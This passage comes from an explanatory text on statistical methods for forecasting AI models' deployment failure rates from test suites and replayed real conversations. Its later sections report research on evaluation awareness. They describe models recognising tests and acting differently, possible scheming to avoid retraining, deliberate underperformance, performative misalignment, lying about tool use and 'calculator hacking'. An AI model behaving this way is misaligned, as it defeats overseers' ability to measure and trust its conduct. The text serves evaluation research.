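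Her method is called post-stratification. The analyst sorts the sample into groups after collecting it and weights each group's rate by its share of the population. Truong and colleagues used it to correct a bias that their own method could have introduced. They had a language model discard any rewritten question that had lost the information needed to answer it, and hard questions might have survived this filter less often than easy ones. So they sorted the original questions into ten clusters by difficulty and restored the clusters' original proportions. They could do this because they had the complete list of questions from before the filtering.

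### Predicting one benchmark from another

Analysts can also estimate a separate weight for each prompt. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Importance Sampling is All You Need* to predict how well a model would write code on a new benchmark from its results on an old one. They converted every prompt to a list of numbers and trained two neural networks to estimate how common such a prompt is, one for the old benchmark and one for the new. The weight is the ratio of the two estimates. To test the method, they merged nine benchmarks into two sets, of 992 and 1,140 problems, and predicted four CodeLlama models' results on each set from their results on the other.

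The score measured how closely the model's code resembled reference solutions. The average error over the eight predictions was 1.1% of the scale, compared with 1.7% for linear regression.

This is weaker evidence for weighting than it seems. The regression's errors in one direction are equal and opposite to its errors in the other. For one model, it was 2.2% too low going from the second set to the first and 2.2% too high going back. We would see the same pattern if every prediction were the old benchmark's average with no correction. The two sets were apparently so similar that the uncorrected average would have been off by only 1.7%, and weighting improved on that by 0.6%. Moving from a suite that is 80% adversarial to traffic that is 1% adversarial is a much harder test.

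### Regression with post-stratification

Instead of weighting cases, an analyst can fit a model that predicts the outcome from the recorded features. She then applies the model to the population:

estimate = Σ (N_g/N) × μ̂(g).

Here N_g/N is the share of the population in group g, and μ̂(g) is the failure rate the fitted model predicts for that group. If μ̂(g) were just the failure rate observed in group g, this would be ordinary post-stratification. The advantage of a regression is that it can also use data from other groups to estimate μ̂(g), usually by partial pooling.

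A regression model can estimate failure rates even for groups missing from the sample. Suppose a suite has coding requests in English, which fail 1% of the time, and in Portuguese, which fail 2% of the time, but its only chats are in English and fail 0.1% of the time. Post-stratification can't estimate the rate for Portuguese chats because the suite has none. A regression in which language and task each multiply the failure rate would predict 0.2%, but only by assuming that Portuguese doubles the rate for chats as it does for coding. If Portuguese chats actually fail 1% of the time, the suite has no data that would reveal the error.

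Kawano and colleagues measured how much borrowing data across groups helps when every group has some data. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from a random tenth of the questions, about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when they used only the answers for each type, and 8.0 when they pooled across types with no other information. It fell to 5.9 when they added each question's difficulty for earlier models, which accounted for most of the improvement, and pooled more strongly among types from the same benchmark.

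### Doubly robust estimation

Weights can be wrong, and so can a regression. A doubly robust estimator uses both and gives the right answer on average if either one is right:

(1/N) Σ μ̂(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ wⱼ [yⱼ − μ̂(xⱼ)].

The sum on the left averages the model's predictions over the N deployment cases, using their recorded features x. The sum on the right weights the gap between outcome and prediction in each of the n sampled cases by w, to estimate the model's average error in deployment.

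Suppose the developer's regression predicts failure rates of 3% for adversarial prompts, 1% for coding and 0.5% for chat. The predictions alone would give a failure rate of 0.68% in deployment. The true rates are 2 percentage points higher for adversarial prompts and 0.4 points lower for chat, so with the right weights the correction is 0.01 × 2 − 0.69 × 0.4, or about −0.26 points. That brings the estimate back to 0.42%. The next table adds the case where she also uses the wrong chat weight, 6.9 instead of 13.8.

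| | Right weights | Chat weight halved |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| Wrong predictions | 0.42% | 0.56% |

When both the weights and the predictions are wrong, the remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes. The chat weight is half what it should be and the chat prediction is 0.4 points too high, so the error is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.69, or about 0.14 points. This is why two mediocre models can produce a good estimate. Unmeasured causes can still bias it, however. If nobody recorded tool use, both the weights and the predictions will omit it.

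*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to human ratings of AI systems. Paid raters may differ from a product's users, see different conversations, or drop out before finishing. To improve the predictions, the researchers added ratings from language models told to answer as a person of a given age, race or education would.

They tested the method on samples they had biased on purpose, so they knew the right answer. One test used 1,000 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset, with GPT-5 ratings standing in for human ones. The biased sample came from conversations in which users had instructions to discuss controversial topics, and the target was conversations without them. Another test used human safety ratings of 300 conversations from the DICES dataset. In the table, coverage is the share of trials in which the 95% interval contained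 the true value.

| Method | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Regression alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Doubly robust, weights from two models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

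On both datasets, weighting alone was worse than no correction. The analyst computes each weight by estimating how much more common a case is in the target, then dividing by the estimated chance that a rater finished rating it. Guerdan and colleagues warn that such ratios vary wildly when the features come from text. Their best version learns the ratio directly instead of making two separate estimates.

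Even that version fell short of 95% coverage on DICES. It also assumes that when people with the same recorded traits rate the same content, their ratings follow the same distribution in both populations. Results will probably be worse if a developer's raters differ from her users in some way she hasn't recorded.

### Many machine ratings and a few human ones

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have a language model judge the outputs instead. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. The machine rates all N conversations, people rate a random subset of m, and the analyst subtracts the machine's average error on that subset:

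(1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/m) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ).

Here f is the machine judge's rating and y is the human rating. Suppose 4% of 100,000 conversations are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 8.4% of all the conversations. People check a random 1,000 and find 40 bad, while the judge flagged 84 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate in this sample is 4.4 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from 8.4% gives a corrected estimate of 4.0%.

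This removes the judge's bias, but it doesn't always improve precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives a variance with one part for each set of ratings, which amounts to

p(1 − p)/N + Var(f − y)/m,

where p is the share the judge flags. In the example, the standard error is 0.71 points. If the company had ignored the judge and used only its 1,000 human ratings, the standard error would have been 0.62. Bad conversations are so rare that the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless conversations, the standard error would fall to 0.37, as good as about 2,700 human ratings.

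A tuned version avoids this trap by deciding how far to trust the machine:

human average + λ × (machine average over all cases − machine average over the human-rated ones).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine's predictions. With the 5% false-alarm rate, the best value is about 0.42, which lowers the standard error to 0.50. Kawano and colleagues saw the same pattern in their phi-4 test. With a weak predictor, the original method raised the typical error from 8.2 to 10.6 points, and tuning λ lowered it to 8.0.

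Both versions need the human-rated cases to be a random sample of the cases the estimate is about. Suppose people had instead checked 1,000 conversations from a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and found that 400 were bad. The judge would have flagged 360 of the bad ones and 30 of the others, or 39% of the conversations, when 40% were bad. The company would conclude that the judge's rate was 1 point too low and raise its estimate from 8.4% to 9.4%, when the true rate is 4%.

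Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older formula that can survive this kind of mismatch:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The red-teaming set still shows that the judge catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so the formula gives (8.4 − 5)/(90 − 5), which is 4.0%. But the formula works only if those two rates are the same in both sets, and they may not be. For example, a judge that wrongly flags permitted translations of hateful text, as happened with GPT-5.5, will raise more false alarms in any month with more translation requests.

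*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) considers a harder situation, in which earlier decisions determined which cases have known outcomes and the population has also changed. Prediction-powered inference doesn't handle either problem, and the paper corrects for both together with a doubly robust estimator.

### A biased set of labels

Companies rarely choose conversations for human review at random. They usually review ones that someone complained about or a filter flagged. Kawano and colleagues simulated the effects of such selection with 68,371 responses from PRISM, each rated from 1 to 100 by the user who received it. Users also chose which responses to continue with, and rated those 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1. The researchers drew biased samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one. They estimated average satisfaction in 63 groups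 of conversations as if the samples were random, and repeated this 100 times.

The estimates were biased, and larger samples only narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. When 5% of responses had labels, the correlation between selection and rating was only about 0.03 in absolute value, but by Meng's identity even a correlation that small can badly bias an estimate from a large sample.

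Prediction-powered inference did not remove the bias. A language model's predicted ratings differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28. The predicted ratings therefore did not reflect most of what made rejected responses worse. The method corrects for the gap between human and machine ratings, but it estimates that gap from the same biased sample. On these averages, roughly four fifths of the bias would remain after the correction.

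An analyst who knew how the sample arose could have given each chosen response a weight of 1/0.54, or 1.85. But a company with a queue of complaints doesn't know that number. Kawano and colleagues conclude that evaluators should use probability samples. When they drew a random tenth of the same responses, using the judge's ratings and basic facts about each conversation cut the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. Having the judge score all 68,371 responses cost about six dollars.

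The researchers set the strength of the bias to match a typical opt-in online survey. A real review queue could be more or less biased. Their advice is hard to dispute after release, at least for the traffic a company is allowed to read, but it can't help a developer before release, when there is no deployment traffic to sample.

### Bounds for what nobody has seen

Suppose contracts with some customers prevent a company from reading 10% of its traffic. In the other 90% it finds a failure rate of 0.4%, from enough random cases that we can ignore sampling error. No weight can fix this, because there are no cases from the unseen part to weight. If u is the failure rate there, the overall rate is

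0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × u = 0.36% + 0.1u.

The rate in the unseen traffic, u, can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 0.36% and 10.36%. These bounds require no assumption about the unseen traffic, and reading more of the visible traffic won't narrow them.

To narrow the range, the company has to make an assumption. If the unseen part fails at most five times as often as the rest, u is at most 2% and the upper limit falls to 0.56%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the choice of five, so the company should explain the basis for it.

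An audit would best support a limit on the private customers' failure rate. They might let an outside firm read a random sample of their conversations and report only how many had failed. The company could also compare failure rates among the customers it can see. If the worst of 200 has three times the average rate, five times the average is a reasonable limit for the private customers, unless whatever makes a customer insist on privacy also makes its work riskier, as might be true of a hospital or a law firm. The product's design can also support a limit, for example if every known failure involves tools and the private customers don't have them. A general impression that the private customers are probably much like the others doesn't support any particular number.

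Starting from the decision is often easier. If the company would withdraw the product at an overall failure rate of 1%, it can solve 0.36% + 0.1u = 1% and find that u would have to be 6.4%, or 16 times the visible rate. People who disagree about whether five is the right limit may well agree that 16 is implausible.

The same approach works for unmeasured causes. The developer can't rule them out, but she can work out how much a cause of a given strength would change her estimate, which is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose that, among prompts of each kind, those the model fails on could be anywhere from half to twice as likely to enter the suite as those it succeeds on. The corrected rate of 0.42% then becomes a range from about 0.21% to 0.83%. If her decision is the same across that range, she can ignore causes of that strength.

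### Signs that a correction has failed

Extreme weights are the easiest sign to spot. An analyst should check how much of the estimate depends on the largest ones. If one of the developer's 50 chats had failed, that prompt alone would have supplied 80% of her estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same danger in a method that samples from a model altered to fail more often, then reweights its failures to estimate the original model's failure rate. The estimate has high variance when a few failures carry most of the weight, and it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

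Moderate weights do not prove that the correction has worked, however. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reweighted logged responses from one set-up of a language model to estimate the quality of others. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the actual size to over 80%. The estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of set-ups correctly, no better than chance, because the log contained too few responses of the kind the other set-ups typically produce. Effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread over the cases in the sample, not whether the sample lacks relevant cases. When Landesberg and Narayan generated new responses from each set-up and scored those, they ranked 94% of the pairs correctly. They used GPT-5's judgements, rather than people's, as the standard of quality.

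Empty groups are easy to miss because software may drop them and rescale the others. If the developer's suite had no chats, dropping that group would give an estimated failure rate of (0.05% + 0.30%)/0.31, or 1.13%, which is right only if chats fail as often as everything else. She should instead report that the suite is missing 69% of deployment, and give bounds.

Finally, the estimate may depend on how the analyst draws the groups. When the developer splits coding requests by tool use, her estimate rises from 0.42% to 1.17%, so the three original groups were too coarse. The split also lowers the effective sample size from 99 to 85. If she also separates ten languages, she will have 40 groups, with only 50 chats to cover ten of them. She should choose a few sensible groupings before looking at the failures, and report the estimate from each. If the estimates differ widely, the answer depends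 mostly on the choice of groups. Close agreement is more encouraging, but if every grouping leaves out tool use, the estimates can all agree on 0.42% when the true rate is 1.17%.

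## Tests that models recognise, and replaying real conversations instead

Reweighting a test suite changes how much each kind of request counts. It relies on the model responding to a request the same way in deployment as in the test, so that only the mix of requests differs. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the model recognises that a request is a test and responds differently for that reason, a suite with exactly the right mix can still give the wrong rate.

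The developer with the corrected failure rate of 0.42% found that her model failed on 1% of coding requests. Suppose the model recognised 80% of those requests as tests and never failed on them, but failed on 5% of the others. If it mistakes only 5% of customers' coding requests for tests, it will fail on 4.75% of their coding requests. Its overall failure rate in deployment will be 1.54%, even though her weights were correct.

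If she had recorded which tests the model recognised, she could have treated recognition as one more feature, like tool use, and increased the weight of the unrecognised coding tests from 20% of the total to 95%. But that requires enough unrecognised tests. If the model recognised 99% of a suite of 1,000, ten prompts would carry 95% of the weight, and the effective sample size would be about 11. If it recognised all of them, there would be no unrecognised tests to give more weight to.

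Recognising a test may make the model look better or worse than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On tests of ability, it may underperform on purpose or cheat.

### Whether models can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers measure several aspects of it separately. A model may be able to identify a test when asked but never mention it unprompted, or it may mention the test without changing its behaviour.

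In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made an early measurement of the ability to recognise tests by asking nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test. Li and colleagues report that the best AUROC scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

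Li and colleagues asked 12 models similar questions about 746 newer transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. The researchers regard the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. They also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

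Some of this ability may just be recognising a format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models. On 500 chat transcripts, the best model scored 0.714, while people in Needham's study scored 0.819. The researchers then used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, so some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. The best score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

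A model that reacts to exam-style formatting will react the same way when a student pastes in her homework. The developer can record the format of each prompt and reweight by it, so this is a case of covariate shift. Reweighting fails when the model responds to a cue that occurs only in tests, or one that nobody has recorded.

### What models say about it

Developers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks can be rare even when the model has the relevant information. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 questions from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

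The researchers also looked inside the six models for a pattern of activity that separates tests from real chats, and found one in each, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the pattern's strength on a given question correlated only weakly with whether the response mentioned a test (below 0.19 in every model), and in four of the six a randomly chosen pattern did at least as well. A low count of such mentions is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

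Recent system cards report both kinds of measurement. In June 2026, Anthropic said that its Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It said that Mythos 5, released the same month, shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always put that awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company examined internal activity in the earlier Mythos Preview and concluded that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

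Even counts of a model's explicit remarks about being tested can conflict. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more of these remarks in that model than in its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, showed fewer. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

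### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's recognition of a test but keep the task the same. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real request. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study with a similar result, in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning.

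Other researchers change what they tell the model. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests under several framings. With no framing, the models complied 18.0% of the time. When told that a grader would assess the answer, they complied 13.2% of the time, as one would expect if models behave better under observation. But when told that the situation was real, they complied even less often, 12.2% of the time. These models seem to have become more careful whenever something suggested that the answer mattered.

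Nayan and colleagues tested 15 correlations across the experiments and found only one that was significant. The models that were best at identifying tests changed their behaviour least when the framing changed. A developer therefore can't use a high recognition score to judge how far to distrust a model's test results.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual explanation of why models behave differently when they recognise a test. Some models appear more aligned when told that they are being monitored, and many researchers read this as scheming, in which the model hides its real goals to avoid retraining. Baek and colleagues told several models that they were deployed and asked whether each exchange was an evaluation. The models still said yes, correctly, between 15% and 55% of the time. Requests written in the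 style of an AI researcher raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points.

Baek and colleagues argue that a schemer who suspects a test should behave well, yet models misbehave in these experiments even though telling them they are deployed doesn't remove the suspicion. They propose that the models are being sycophantic, acting out the misbehaviour that researchers seem to want. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The 15–55% figure comes from short texts paired with programming questions, while the misbehaviour comes from a different dataset, so we don't know whether the models suspected a test in the conversations where they misbehaved. Baek and colleagues also concede that a sophisticated schemer might choose to look misaligned if it considered the cues unreliable.

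The dispute is about whether tests underestimate or overestimate the rate of misbehaviour in deployment. They would underestimate it if the model is scheming and behaves better in tests, and overestimate it if the model misbehaves more in tests because it is performing for researchers.

### Rewriting the tests

One remedy for test prompts that models recognise is to rewrite them. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) started with 371 role-playing scenarios. A language model produced seven versions of each that sounded more natural, and a probe that reads another model's internal activity picked the version that looked most like real use. Six models then answered the originals and the rewrites. On average, deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points with the rewritten prompts, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Taken at face value, these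 results mean that the original tests made the models look worse than they would be in deployment.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the probe classed 26.4% of the rewrites as deployment-like, up from 14.8% of the originals, so most still resembled tests. Second, rewriting can change the task. In one original, the model plays an employee who is spreading rumours about a colleague called Emily, and must answer a co-worker's question in character. In the rewrite, a user who wants Emily's promotion asks for advice on what to say. Playing a liar and advising one are different requests, so a model that refuses to give the advice has not become more honest in the same situation. Changes like this probably account for some of the 25 points.

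### How deployment simulation works

Developers can reuse real prompts instead of writing test prompts. In deployment simulation, a new model writes the next reply in conversations that people have had with an earlier model. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this five-step method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
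2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure its rate in the replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

Because the messages are a random sample of real traffic, the developer doesn't need to reweight them, at least for the period and users they came from. The developer also doesn't have to anticipate every way the model might fail, but does need enough conversations for a failure to appear and an audit good enough to detect it.

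Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, advice on violent crime or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation, so the rates are per reply, not per conversation.

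### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, the kind built from earlier models' failures. The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of content, so three changes of model give 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right in 84% of cases where the rate changed that much.

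There are only thirteen cases, and three of the difficult prompts' six errors were ties. No model had produced any unsafe output on the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those ties, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. But a test that can't detect a change has a real weakness, so counting ties as errors seems fair. If we include the smaller changes, the simulation is right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

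Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

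OpenAI made that comparison with a proper scoring rule. The simulation beat the "same rate as last time" forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
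| Advice on violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Someone relying on the old rate would have expected no change. The simulation also forecast that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, but it rose.

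The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, where it was 21 times too low. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in a retrospective test that their audit would have caught it before that release. The method could therefore detect the problem in one model and still greatly underestimate how common it would be in a later one.

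The simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This is expected because repeating the old rate works well when little changes. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change. A large forecast change is a good reason to investigate before release, but not a reliable estimate of the new rate.

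### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users now ask for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (replay on GPT-5.2's conversations / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual).

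The first factor captures only the change in conversations, because the model and the replay conditions stay the same. The second captures only the difference between the replay and the real product, because the model and the source of conversations stay the same. If one factor is 2 and the other is a half, they cancel, and the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

With perfect replay conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the replay conditions must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Reweighting the conversations could in principle correct for the change in conversations, which is covariate shift, but not for the larger errors, which arose because the model behaved differently in the replay. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live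 product. OpenAI says it has since fixed this. If the suspicion is right and the fix works, later forecasts should be better, but this needs testing on another release.

A developer can look for this problem before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. For harassment, the replay gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, when its real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the forecast for GPT-5.4 by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But making the same adjustment for all nine kinds of content in the comparison with difficult prompts improves only four forecasts and worsens four, so the replay is more useful for warning that a forecast may be wrong than for correcting it.

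### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a replay. GPT-5.2 produced the conversations, and separate copies of it tried to classify them. Other monitors searched its reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming, meaning reasoning about how its work will be overseen. The ranges in the table cover different groups of tests.

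| Measure | Standard tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says it is an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

All three rates for the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real traffic. Digital Today reports that the share classified as tests was 5.12%. Much of the real traffic that the model classified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

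At least 98.9% of standard tests were recognisable, so reweighting by recognition would not work for GPT-5.2, just as it did not in the example where ten prompts carried nearly all the weight. The figures do not show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in all those tests. It identified an alignment test in its reasoning at most about a quarter of the time, and noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does.

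The replay result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In practice, a new model continues a predecessor's conversations, and the earlier replies may not sound like its own. In independent work, Li and colleagues had six models judge how test-like conversations written by each of the six seemed. The model that had written the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in those judgements. When the judging models rewrote up to nine of the last messages, the original writer still accounted for 8.4% to 11.3%. Replaying therefore doesn't remove every trace of the earlier model, though Li and colleagues did not test whether those traces change behaviour.

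### Conversations that use tools

An ordinary chat can continue from its text alone, but an agent's next step may depend on the contents of a folder or a website's response, and the developer can't test an unreleased model by letting it act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

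At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But they had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed.

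OpenAI has since used the approach on a newer model. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show. The comparison still holds if the simulation makes both models look better by the same proportion, but it could mislead if Astra is better than Sol at recognising simulations.

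### Which conversations to replay

Researchers who replay real traffic still have to choose a reference class, because they must decide which traffic to use, including the period it comes from. Williams and colleagues sampled from long windows, such as 11 December to 31 January for GPT-5.2, to broaden coverage and reduce the effect of seasonal changes. They later concluded that recent weeks might have worked better. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. Some of that weekly variation came from changes OpenAI made to the product.

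This is again Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs 5 times in 100,000 replies, OpenAI's 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 would contain about ten cases, but an average week of that sample would contain only one or two. A company with OpenAI's traffic can replay more conversations from the last week, but a small company may not have more to replay. Conversations from a week in August will also include little homework, however many are replayed.

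The choice of users matters more. The forecasts cover ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They leave out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, conversations with attached files, use of Codex, and everything that reaches the models through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. A hospital that builds a product on the API is outside the class. The later check doesn't help the hospital either, because OpenAI compared the forecasts with traffic from the same kinds of users, and even a perfect match would show only that the method works for those users.

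Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its logs, so Williams and colleagues at the company tried WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

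Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which makes some forms of dishonesty harder to grade. When OpenAI hid the reasoning from its grader, the average WildChat error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. An error of two or three times is tolerable for comparing kinds of misbehaviour whose rates differ a hundredfold, but too large for deciding whether a new model is 30% worse than the old one. WildChat may also suit OpenAI better than its competitors, because the conversations were with OpenAI's models.

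### OpenAI as its own examiner

OpenAI chose the kinds of misbehaviour, ran the simulation, supplied the graders and measured the outcome. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If a grader misses half of all fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured rate will agree with each other at half the true rate.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in their baseline figures. Correcting these weakened the evidence for the simulation's advantage over difficult prompts, raising the p-value for the April predictions from 0.006 to 0.047. They say this result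 should not count as confirmatory.

OpenAI made only the 6 March predictions before a release, and applied the method to the three earlier models in retrospect. The March predictions scored better than the difficult prompts, but not significantly (p = 0.13), and slightly worse than repeating the old rates. The evidence that simulation can forecast rates before release is weaker than the paper's title suggests, though the April predictions were still blind.

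Li and colleagues' experiment independently tests how replayed conversations look to a model, but not whether the forecasts come true. A full replication needs access to the model before release and a measured rate afterwards, and outsiders have neither. Another developer could do it with its own traffic. An outside researcher could publish forecasts from WildChat once a model is available, but would still depend on the developer to learn whether they were right.

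## What a sample with few or no failures shows

OpenAI's replays of real conversations measured kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least once or twice in 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in ten million will probably not turn up in any replay or test suite a developer can afford. If she finds no failures, what she can infer depends on how many trials she ran, whether they were independent, and which cases they represent.

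### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n.

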